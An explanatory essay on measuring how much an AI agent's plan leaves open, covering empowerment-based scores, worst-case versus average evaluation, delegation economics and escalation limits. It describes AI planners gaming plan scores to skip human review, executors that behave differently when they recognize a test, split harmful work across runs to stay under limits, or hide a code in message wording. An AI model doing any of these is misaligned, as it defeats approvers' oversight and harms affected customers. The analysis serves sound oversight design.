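When each action has exactly one result, the action determines the outcome, so $H(Y \mid X) = 0$ and the formula reduces to $H(Y)$. The agent maximizes $H(Y)$ by picking one action for each reachable outcome and using those actions equally often. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, conclude that empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

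Their maze example shows how empowerment differs from a count of action sequences. An agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 3,125 action sequences, but on an open grid these lead to only 61 squares, so the empowerment is 5.93 bits rather than the 11.61 bits that counting sequences would give.

We can score a plan by its steering capacity, which is the channel capacity when the inputs are the actions that comply with the plan and the output is the approver's description of the outcome. Plans A and B each allow six outcomes, from three readings of "obsolete" and two backup stores, so each has a steering capacity of $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits. Plan C allows one outcome, so its steering capacity is 0 bits.

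The 1,000 notices no longer affect the score, and nobody had to assign them a weight, because actions with the same result count as one. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, all but one of which have the same effect. If the agent uses them equally often, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, which makes it look as if the agent has almost no influence. The capacity is one bit, because the agent has two distinct choices.

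#### Deciding which outcomes are different

Before merging actions that have the same result, someone must decide what counts as the same result. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The page looks the same either way, but the two actions feel different to the person turning it.

Their answer is to use whatever the agent itself perceives, which suits a robot looking for useful places to be. Here the approver has to supply the description, because the executor can tell its own emails apart and Plan C would score 9.97 bits again if measured by the executor's perceptions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does something similar with a mathematical "sensor" that picks out which parts of the future count.

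The score depends on how the outcomes are described. If the company doesn't care where the backup goes, Plans A and B have three outcomes and score 1.58 bits. If it only cares whether any customer was wrongly deleted, they have two outcomes and score 1 bit. Leaving a detail out of the description can also hide a risk. Treating all polite notices as equal assumes that nobody uses their wording as a code, but 1,000 wordings are enough to pass a three-digit number to an outsider in every run.

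Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tried to automate part of this judgment. Language model agents receive observations as text, and counting states directly treats two phrasings of the same situation as different states. Their method converts text into numerical representations that are close together when meanings are similar, then estimates from recorded runs how much each action reveals about later states. On text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates stayed close to the true values when the researchers reworded the descriptions, while direct counting did much worse.

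This method would probably treat most polite notices as equivalent, but a program that judges by similar meaning might also merge "deleted 200 customers" with "deleted 5,000 customers". The method also estimates influence under the agent's actual behavior instead of the maximum, so it fails the trust test, as entropy based on tested habits does.

#### Capacity and value

Steering capacity passes the restriction test and the trust test, and it passes the harmless-variety test if the approver merges outcomes sensibly. It fails the disaster test, because an outcome counts the same however bad it is:

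| What the plan leaves open | Steering capacity | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Delete closed accounts, or everyone without a recent purchase | 1 bit | 5,000 customers |
| Delete closed accounts, or flagged duplicates too | 1 bit | 200 customers |
| Which of 1,000 reference numbers to put on the backup | 9.97 bits | 0 customers |

The last row assumes that the approver records the reference number as part of the outcome. If a plan leaves one bit undetermined, an executor can do as much damage as any plan in this example allows.

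*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a stronger version of this point. In its example, a robot assists a person who has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. The robot can clear the way to the goals, which gives 13 possible histories (the person reaches one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reaches none) and 3.70 bits of capacity. It can instead block the goals and switch on a board of seven toggles that are irrelevant to every goal. The person can then flip one toggle or none at each step, which gives 512 possible histories and 9 bits. A robot that maximized the person's capacity would choose the toggles and leave the person unable to reach any goal.

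They also show that information alone can't distinguish success from failure. Suppose a person has two possible goals and one interface delivers the chosen goal 90% of the time. A second interface is identical except that it swaps the goals, so the person never gets what they want. In both cases, an observer learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal from the outcome.

Steering capacity can also understate harm that happens by chance. Suppose a plan lets the executor choose a method that wrongly deletes 5,000 customers one time in a hundred and otherwise does no harm. That method deletes 50 customers on average, but the steering capacity is only about 0.005 bits because the executor's choice rarely changes the result. An approver who relied on capacity would ignore the risk. Calculating capacity exactly also becomes impractical for long runs because, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment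 as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out, the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

### Worst case or average

The harder disagreement is whether an approver should judge a plan by its worst result. Werner defines a strategy's worst-case value, which he calls pessimistic but safe, and its best-case value, which he calls optimistic but unsafe. He also defines an expected value that lies between them. In his view, a careful pessimist won't use the expected value, because a very bad outcome is still possible even when the expected value is good.

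The case for judging a plan by the worst result it permits is strongest when a mistake would be rare, huge and permanent. A company that loses 5,000 customers' records can't make up for it with 500 perfect runs. The same is true when the approver has no reliable probabilities, as is usual with a new executor.

The worst case ignores how likely each result is. A plan that is certain to lose 4,900 customers has a better worst result than Plan B, which loses four on average with the tested executor, so anyone who chose strictly by worst case would pick the certain loss. They would also refuse nearly all open-ended work, some of which is valuable.

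Defenders can reply that the worst case should be used to set a limit, not to rank plans. With a limit of 100 lost customers, for example, the approver rejects both of these plans and then chooses among acceptable plans by their average results. The dreadful worst case for open-ended work is real because the plan permits it. The approver may accept that risk, but it's better to do so knowingly.

The average makes more sense for routine work. Suppose an executor answers 10,000 emails a day and a bad answer costs $20. If 1% of answers are bad and the errors are independent, the daily cost will usually be close to $2,000. The worst case, in which every answer is bad, would cost $200,000, but under those assumptions it is too unlikely to plan around.

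But one executor's errors often aren't independent, because the executor can repeat the same misreading in every email. The executor's habits can also change. An average can also fail to show the risk of a catastrophe, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000 customers has the same average as losing five every time.

Part of the reply is mathematical. Suppose the executor's real behavior differs from its tested behavior by a share $\delta$ of runs. Then the true average differs from the estimate by at most

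$$\delta \times R(P)$$

For the emails, the range is $20 per answer, so if an extra 5% of answers went wrong, the average cost would rise by at most $1 per answer. For Plan B, a change in only 1% of runs could lose an average of 50 more customers per run. Errors in the probabilities can change the average more when the range is large, so the approver can safely rely on an average with somewhat wrong probabilities only when the range is small.

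Whether to treat the executor's behavior as random or deliberate is still disputed. If bad options occur at random, their past frequencies are useful evidence and the average is a fair summary. But if an executor might save a bad option for when it would do the most damage, past frequencies are poor evidence and $\delta$ could be large.

### Between the two

One compromise is the worst result within a given likelihood, called value at risk in finance. The approver picks a small probability $\alpha$ and finds the smallest loss that the executor exceeds in at most a share $\alpha$ of runs. Suppose an executor takes the flagged-duplicates reading 2% of the time and the no-recent-purchase reading 0.5% of the time. Its average loss under Plan B is then 29 customers.

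| Share of runs $\alpha$ | Worst result outside that share | Average result within the worst share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 580 |
| 1% | 200 | 2,600 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The middle column excludes very unlikely disasters of unlimited severity, which solves the main problem with the range. But it also ignores how bad the excluded outcomes are. If the no-recent-purchase reading deleted 50,000 customers instead of 5,000, the 1% figure would still be 200. The right-hand column, usually called expected shortfall, would rise from 2,600 to 25,100, so it seems the better choice for an approver who fears disasters.

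Both columns need probabilities, so they fail the trust test, and neither would reflect a reading that the executor has never used in tests.

Another compromise makes the approver's distrust explicit. Assume that the executor follows its tested habits except in a share $\varepsilon$ of runs, in which it does the worst thing the plan permits:

$$\text{score} = (1-\varepsilon) \times \text{average loss} + \varepsilon \times \text{worst loss}$$

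| $\varepsilon$ | Plans A and B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 0 |
| 1% | 54 | 0 |
| 10% | 504 | 0 |

Here the 5,000-customer reading counts even though nobody has observed it, but someone still has to choose $\varepsilon$. If the executor behaves the same way in tests and in real work, the upper limit from clean test runs is a reasonable guide, about 1% after 300 runs. If the executor might recognize a test, choosing $\varepsilon$ requires a judgment about its motives, and an approver who can't defend any value below 100% has to use the worst case.

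## How much a plan should leave open, and how a score can mislead

Accepting the draft of a plan with the lowest score can be a serious mistake. The executor learns things during the run that nobody knew when the approver read the plan, and a plan that leaves nothing open may keep the executor from using that knowledge. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s as optimal delegation. In their version, a principal decides how much freedom to give an agent who knows more than the principal does but wants something slightly different.

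### The price of fixing everything

Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Bengt Holmström with introducing the problem in 1977 and solving its standard case. In that case, the right action is a number equal to a fact $\theta$, which only the executor sees and which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The executor prefers an action higher than the right one by a constant $b$, its bias. For example, an executor that orders storage space may like to have some to spare. The approver's loss from action $a$ is the squared error $(a-\theta)^2$. Because nobody else sees the fact, nobody else could tell whether the executor had complied with a plan that said "choose the action equal to the fact". The approver can only decide in advance which actions to allow.

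If the plan allows any number, the executor always picks $\theta + b$ and the loss is $b^2$. If the plan fixes the action at 0.5, the average loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. The approver can also set a cap $c$. The executor then picks what it wants up to the cap, and picks the cap itself when it wants more. Ball and Gao give the condition for the best cap, which is that it equals the average of the facts for which it binds. It binds when $\theta$ is above $c-b$, so

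$$c = \frac{(c-b)+1}{2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c = 1-b$$

The average loss under this cap is $b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3$.

| Executor's bias | Full freedom | Best cap | Action fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (cap at 1) | 0.0833 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 (cap at 0.9) | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 (cap at 0.7) | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 (cap at 0.5) | 0.0833 |

With a bias of 0.1, the plan that leaves nothing open produces almost ten times the loss of the cap. With a bias of 0.5, the best cap binds for every fact, so the approver does equally well by fixing the action.

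The full-freedom column also shows why a measure of openness does not measure risk. Any score that depends only on the plan is the same in every row, because the plan is the same, but the loss from that freedom is 25 times as large with a bias of 0.5 as with a bias of 0.1.

Judging a plan by its worst permitted result doesn't solve this. A plan that allows any action from 0 to 0.9 has a worst loss of 1, which happens if the fact is 1 and the executor picks 0. The fixed plan has a worst loss of 0.25. An approver who went by the worst case would choose the fixed plan and accept an average loss of 0.0833 instead of 0.0087. That is reasonable if the executor might pick 0 out of malice. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies that situation, in which a designer doesn't know whether an AI wants to help or hurt, and limits its information and discretion to bound the damage. But it's a lot of extra loss to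 accept if the executor only likes a bit of spare storage.

#### Misjudging the executor

The best cap depends on the bias, which the approver has to guess. Suppose the approver believes the bias is 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, but the true bias is 0.5. The average loss is then 0.142, about 16 times what the approver expected and well above the 0.0833 from a fixed action. If the approver instead fears a bias of 0.5 and fixes the action, but the true bias is only 0.1, the average loss is 0.0833 instead of 0.0087. Compared with the best choice for the true bias, too much distrust adds slightly more loss in this example than too much trust, though that would change if large errors did permanent harm.

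People may be poor at guessing what an AI will do when a plan leaves choices open. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports evidence that people project human traits, and their own, onto AI systems, and shows how these misperceptions distort what they delegate.

The guess matters less if the approver delegates only certain kinds of decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that delegating every decision to an AI is rational only if the AI is almost perfectly aligned. Delegating particular types of problem can be rational even if the AI is moderately misaligned, provided its greater knowledge or ability makes up for the misalignment.

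#### When a cap is the wrong restriction

The cap is best in the standard case partly because the facts are evenly spread. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives a case where a cap is not best. The right action is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the bias is 0.1, so the executor would otherwise choose 0.5 or 1.0. A plan that allows only 0.4 and 0.9 causes no loss, because the allowed action nearest to the executor's choice is always the right one. The best cap, at 0.9, lets the executor choose 0.5 when it should choose 0.4, for an average loss of 0.005. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives more general conditions under which a single interval of allowed actions is best, and these hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

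Caps lose their advantage if the approver has no idea how the facts are distributed. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) judge each rule by its largest loss across all possible facts. By this measure, no fixed rule does better than full freedom when the bias is at most 0.5, because any rule that responds to the executor's information exposes the approver to the full bias for some fact.

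When a plan leaves two choices open, it can be best to restrict them jointly. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds cases in which the principal should fix the sum of two decisions and leave the split to the agent. Suppose the executor orders storage for two departments whose needs are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and it wants to order 0.5 too much for each. The best separate caps fix both orders at 0.5, for a total expected loss of 0.167. Fixing the combined order at 1 and letting the executor divide it halves the loss to 0.083, even though this leaves a choice open to a badly biased executor. The executor can't inflate the total, but it can still use what it knows about which department needs more.

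Restrictions can also affect how hard the executor works. In Ball and Gao's main model, the agent must spend effort to learn the fact. The best plan may then forbid the choice the agent would make if it stayed uninformed, because an agent that can fall back on that choice has less reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole find in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that giving an agent more effective control over decisions encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control. An approver who left no choices open might therefore get an executor that never checks anything, although neither paper is about AI systems.

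#### Details that go out of date

The working note *An author should fix what the executor can't determine* recommends that a plan's author fix the goal, the limits, and any choice that the situation doesn't decide. The executor should work out whatever it can find by looking, because any detail in the plan may be out of date by the time it acts.

The deletion plan's author should define "obsolete", because nothing in the database shows what the company meant by it. But a plan that listed the account numbers to delete would be wrong if a customer reopened one of those accounts before the run. "Delete the accounts that are closed when the run starts" determines just as much and stays correct. The note allows two exceptions, an executor that isn't competent to decide and a situation that won't change, and a biased executor is a third.

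### Lowering the score without settling anything

Suppose the company rewards its planning system for plans with low scores. Some ways to lower a score leave the executor as free as before, and the planner may use them without intending to. If the approver collects several drafts and picks the one with the lowest score, that choice will favor drafts that happen to score low without constraining the executor more.

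A planner can make a plan look less open by padding it with trivial decisions and settling them. Plan A leaves two of four consequential decisions open. If the planner adds sixteen settled trivial ones, such as the name of the log file and the time zone of its timestamps, and the scorer counts them all, the share left open falls from 50% to 10%. Padding also lowers the growth rate, which is measured per step, but it doesn't change the number of compliant runs, their total entropy or the range of results. The approver can expose padding by listing the consequential decisions before the planner starts writing and using that list for every draft. Padding may also make the agent perform worse, since Liu and colleagues found that even sensible extra phases could lower an agent's success.

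A score can also mislead when a choice is moved somewhere the approver won't look. For example, the step "delete the obsolete records" could become "run the cleanup script". If the script already exists and the executor can't change it, the plan leaves nothing open, but an approver who hasn't read the script doesn't know what they have approved. If the executor can edit the script or has to supply the cutoff date, the choice of records is as open as it was in Plan A.

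A defined term can also make a plan look more precise than it is. For example, a plan might define "obsolete" as "no longer needed under the retention policy" when the policy doesn't mention purchases or duplicates.

Every measure calculated from the plan's wording, including the range, will miss a choice hidden in a term or script. Repeated test runs may reveal it, but only if the executor interprets the plan differently between runs. The better check is to replace each term with its definition and each script with its commands, until every remaining condition is one the database can test. The approver should also lock the script's version and compare the records it would delete from a copy of the table with the records that should be deleted.

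The planner can also merge several choices into one broad step. Suppose "archive the obsolete records" replaces the separate decisions about which records to delete and where to put the backup. If the approver builds the list of decisions from the plan's own steps, Plan A's share of open decisions falls from 50% (two of four) to 33% (one of three), even though the executor can still choose among the same six combinations. Broad steps also raise compliance scores, because almost any run will match them.

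| Trick | Scores it improves | Scores that still work | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding with trivial settled decisions | Share of decisions; growth rate per step | Number of runs; total entropy; range | One list of decisions, written before the drafts |
| Hiding a choice in a term or script | Everything worked out from the wording | Variation between test runs, if the executor varies | Expand the terms and scripts, then lock them |
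| Merging choices into a broad step | Share of decisions, if the list follows the plan's steps; entropy of step labels | Number of runs and range, counted by individual command | Score commands instead of steps |

To counter all three tricks, the approver can ask a second system or a person to find two runs that both comply with the plan but end differently. One such pair refutes a claim that the plan leaves nothing important open, but failing to find one proves much less, as with the search for a worst run.

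### Scores and rules in use

GitLab, which makes software for developers, has come closest to putting a score on plans. *Plan readiness scoring* (2026), a design document last changed in April 2026, left almost everything undecided, including how to calculate the score and where to display it. One candidate signal was the balance of resolved and pending decisions, which is close to the share of decisions left open. A planner could defeat it by padding the list with resolved decisions or by leaving pending ones off.

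A more detailed proposal, GitLab's *WS-6*, describes a score from 0 to 100. Plans scoring 70 or more would proceed without friction, those scoring 40 to 69 would trigger a mild warning, and those scoring lower would trigger a stronger one. The cutoffs are examples, and users could proceed whatever the score. The proposal mentions customers who want approval checkpoints but warns that heavily enforced workflows slow people down. A possible later version would automatically approve plans scoring 80 or more, so gaming the score would let a plan skip human review.

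By late 2026, GitLab had released an experimental feature that rates each piece of work Low, Medium or High for readiness, based on how complete, clear and well scoped it is, and suggests improvements. GitLab's *Workplan* documentation describes the feature as not ready for production use. The agent pauses after writing a plan so that a person can review it. A separate log records the decisions the AI assistant made while planning, which could help an approver spot choices that nobody made deliberately.

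A readiness rating doesn't measure discretion, though. A plan to delete every customer without a recent purchase could be complete, clear and well scoped, and so earn a High rating. The same AI assistant drafts and rates the plans, so relying on the rating means trusting the system it is supposed to check.

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* gives instructions for the long plans that its coding agent Codex follows, but it doesn't include a score. The plan must define every technical term in plain language, give exact commands and their expected output, and describe backups for destructive steps. When something is ambiguous, the plan's author should settle it and explain the choice. An approver could use these rules as a checklist for finding hidden choices. For example, the step "run the cleanup script" would fail several of them.

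But the same guidance tells the executor to "resolve ambiguities autonomously" and not to ask the user for next steps. It also tells the executor to revise the plan as it works and log its decisions, so the approver has read only the first version. A log entry recording that the executor took "obsolete" to mean "no purchase in two years" would help an auditor, but the records might already be gone.

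Delegation envelopes remain a proposal. Armesto and Kolb, executives at a software company, present theirs as a conceptual framework and report no experiments. Their example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200, but must escalate if the trip is international, there is a visa risk or the fare rises by more than 200. They also suggest that the agent should have to be more confident that an action is allowed the more serious it is.

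### Returning a choice to the approver

The fare limit is an example of a general rule that the executor has to ask, rather than choose for itself, whenever the stakes of a choice exceed a limit $T$.

In Plan A, only the choice of records (5,000 customers) and the backup location (the equivalent of 50) have any stakes. The executor asks one question per run if $T$ is 100 and two if $T$ is 10.

Answering questions takes time. A weekly job with one question per run interrupts the approver 52 times a year. But if the approver answers "closed accounts only" and someone writes the answer into the plan, one question is enough. Armesto and Kolb make a similar point about institutions, which approve rules instead of each action separately.

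Choices that differ each time can't be settled once like this. Suppose a company rebooks 1,000 trips a year, fare increases are spread evenly between 0 and 400, and each review takes five minutes. If a person reviews every increase above 200, that is 500 trips, or about 42 hours a year. A limit of 300 halves that. The workload can change more sharply, as in Pal and Bhattacharya's purchasing log, where a slightly stricter limit meant that nearly every case needed a person.

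Armesto and Kolb propose several measures for finding a sensible limit. Ratification burden is the human time spent per authorized action, which is 150 seconds per trip with the 200 limit above. The false-autonomy rate measures unauthorized actions the agent took without asking, and the over-escalation rate measures questions it didn't need to ask. They recommend judging these two rates together, because an agent that escalates everything is safe but unusable.

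Their measure of escalation precision is less convincing. It counts an escalation as useful if the reviewer changed the outcome or "confirmed a required approval boundary". Every fare above 200 crosses such a boundary, so precision could be close to 100% even if reviewers approved every request without reading it. The share of reviews that changed the outcome would be more informative.

The rule also needs something other than the executor to judge the stakes. An executor that misreads "obsolete" and is about to delete 5,000 customer records by mistake doesn't detect the error, so it doesn't stop to ask. A separate checker can list the records before the deletion and block it if any belong to an open account, without relying on the executor's judgment.

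An executor can also stay under a limit by splitting the work across runs. With a limit of 100 wrongly deleted customers per run, it could delete 99 at a time and reach 5,000 in 51 runs. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on the whole sequence of actions, which can include a limit on cumulative risk.

#### Small allowances

A subtler problem is an executor that always takes slightly more than it should. Suppose the travel agent always picks comfortable flights that cost 150 extra. Each choice is under the limit, so the agent never asks anyone about it, and over 1,000 trips the company overpays by 150,000.

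For an approver who doesn't know how the facts are distributed, He and colleagues' best rule bans small departures from a default action. The default is always allowed, actions in a gap just above it are never allowed, and a range of higher actions is sometimes allowed. With a bias of 0.5, the default is about 0.41 and the gap runs up to about 0.59. If the plan allowed actions just above the default, the executor would take them even when the fact was 0. The executor wants to jump past the gap only when the fact is high enough to justify it.

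The higher range has random limits, and He and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure with an approval stage. The approver announces the minimum for the higher range, and the executor either keeps the default or applies for more, which is granted with a fixed probability. This procedure lowers the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17 when the bias is 0.5, but makes almost no difference when the bias is 0.1. Few companies would want to reject good requests at random, and Jia, whose best rule uses a randomly drawn cap, admits that literal lotteries of this kind are uncommon.

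The gap can be useful without a lottery. The travel agent could book the cheapest flight that arrives on time, with no allowance for small upgrades, and ask a person when a traveler has a reason to take a much more expensive one. Or the company could fix the travel budget for the year and let the agent decide which trips deserve the extra money.
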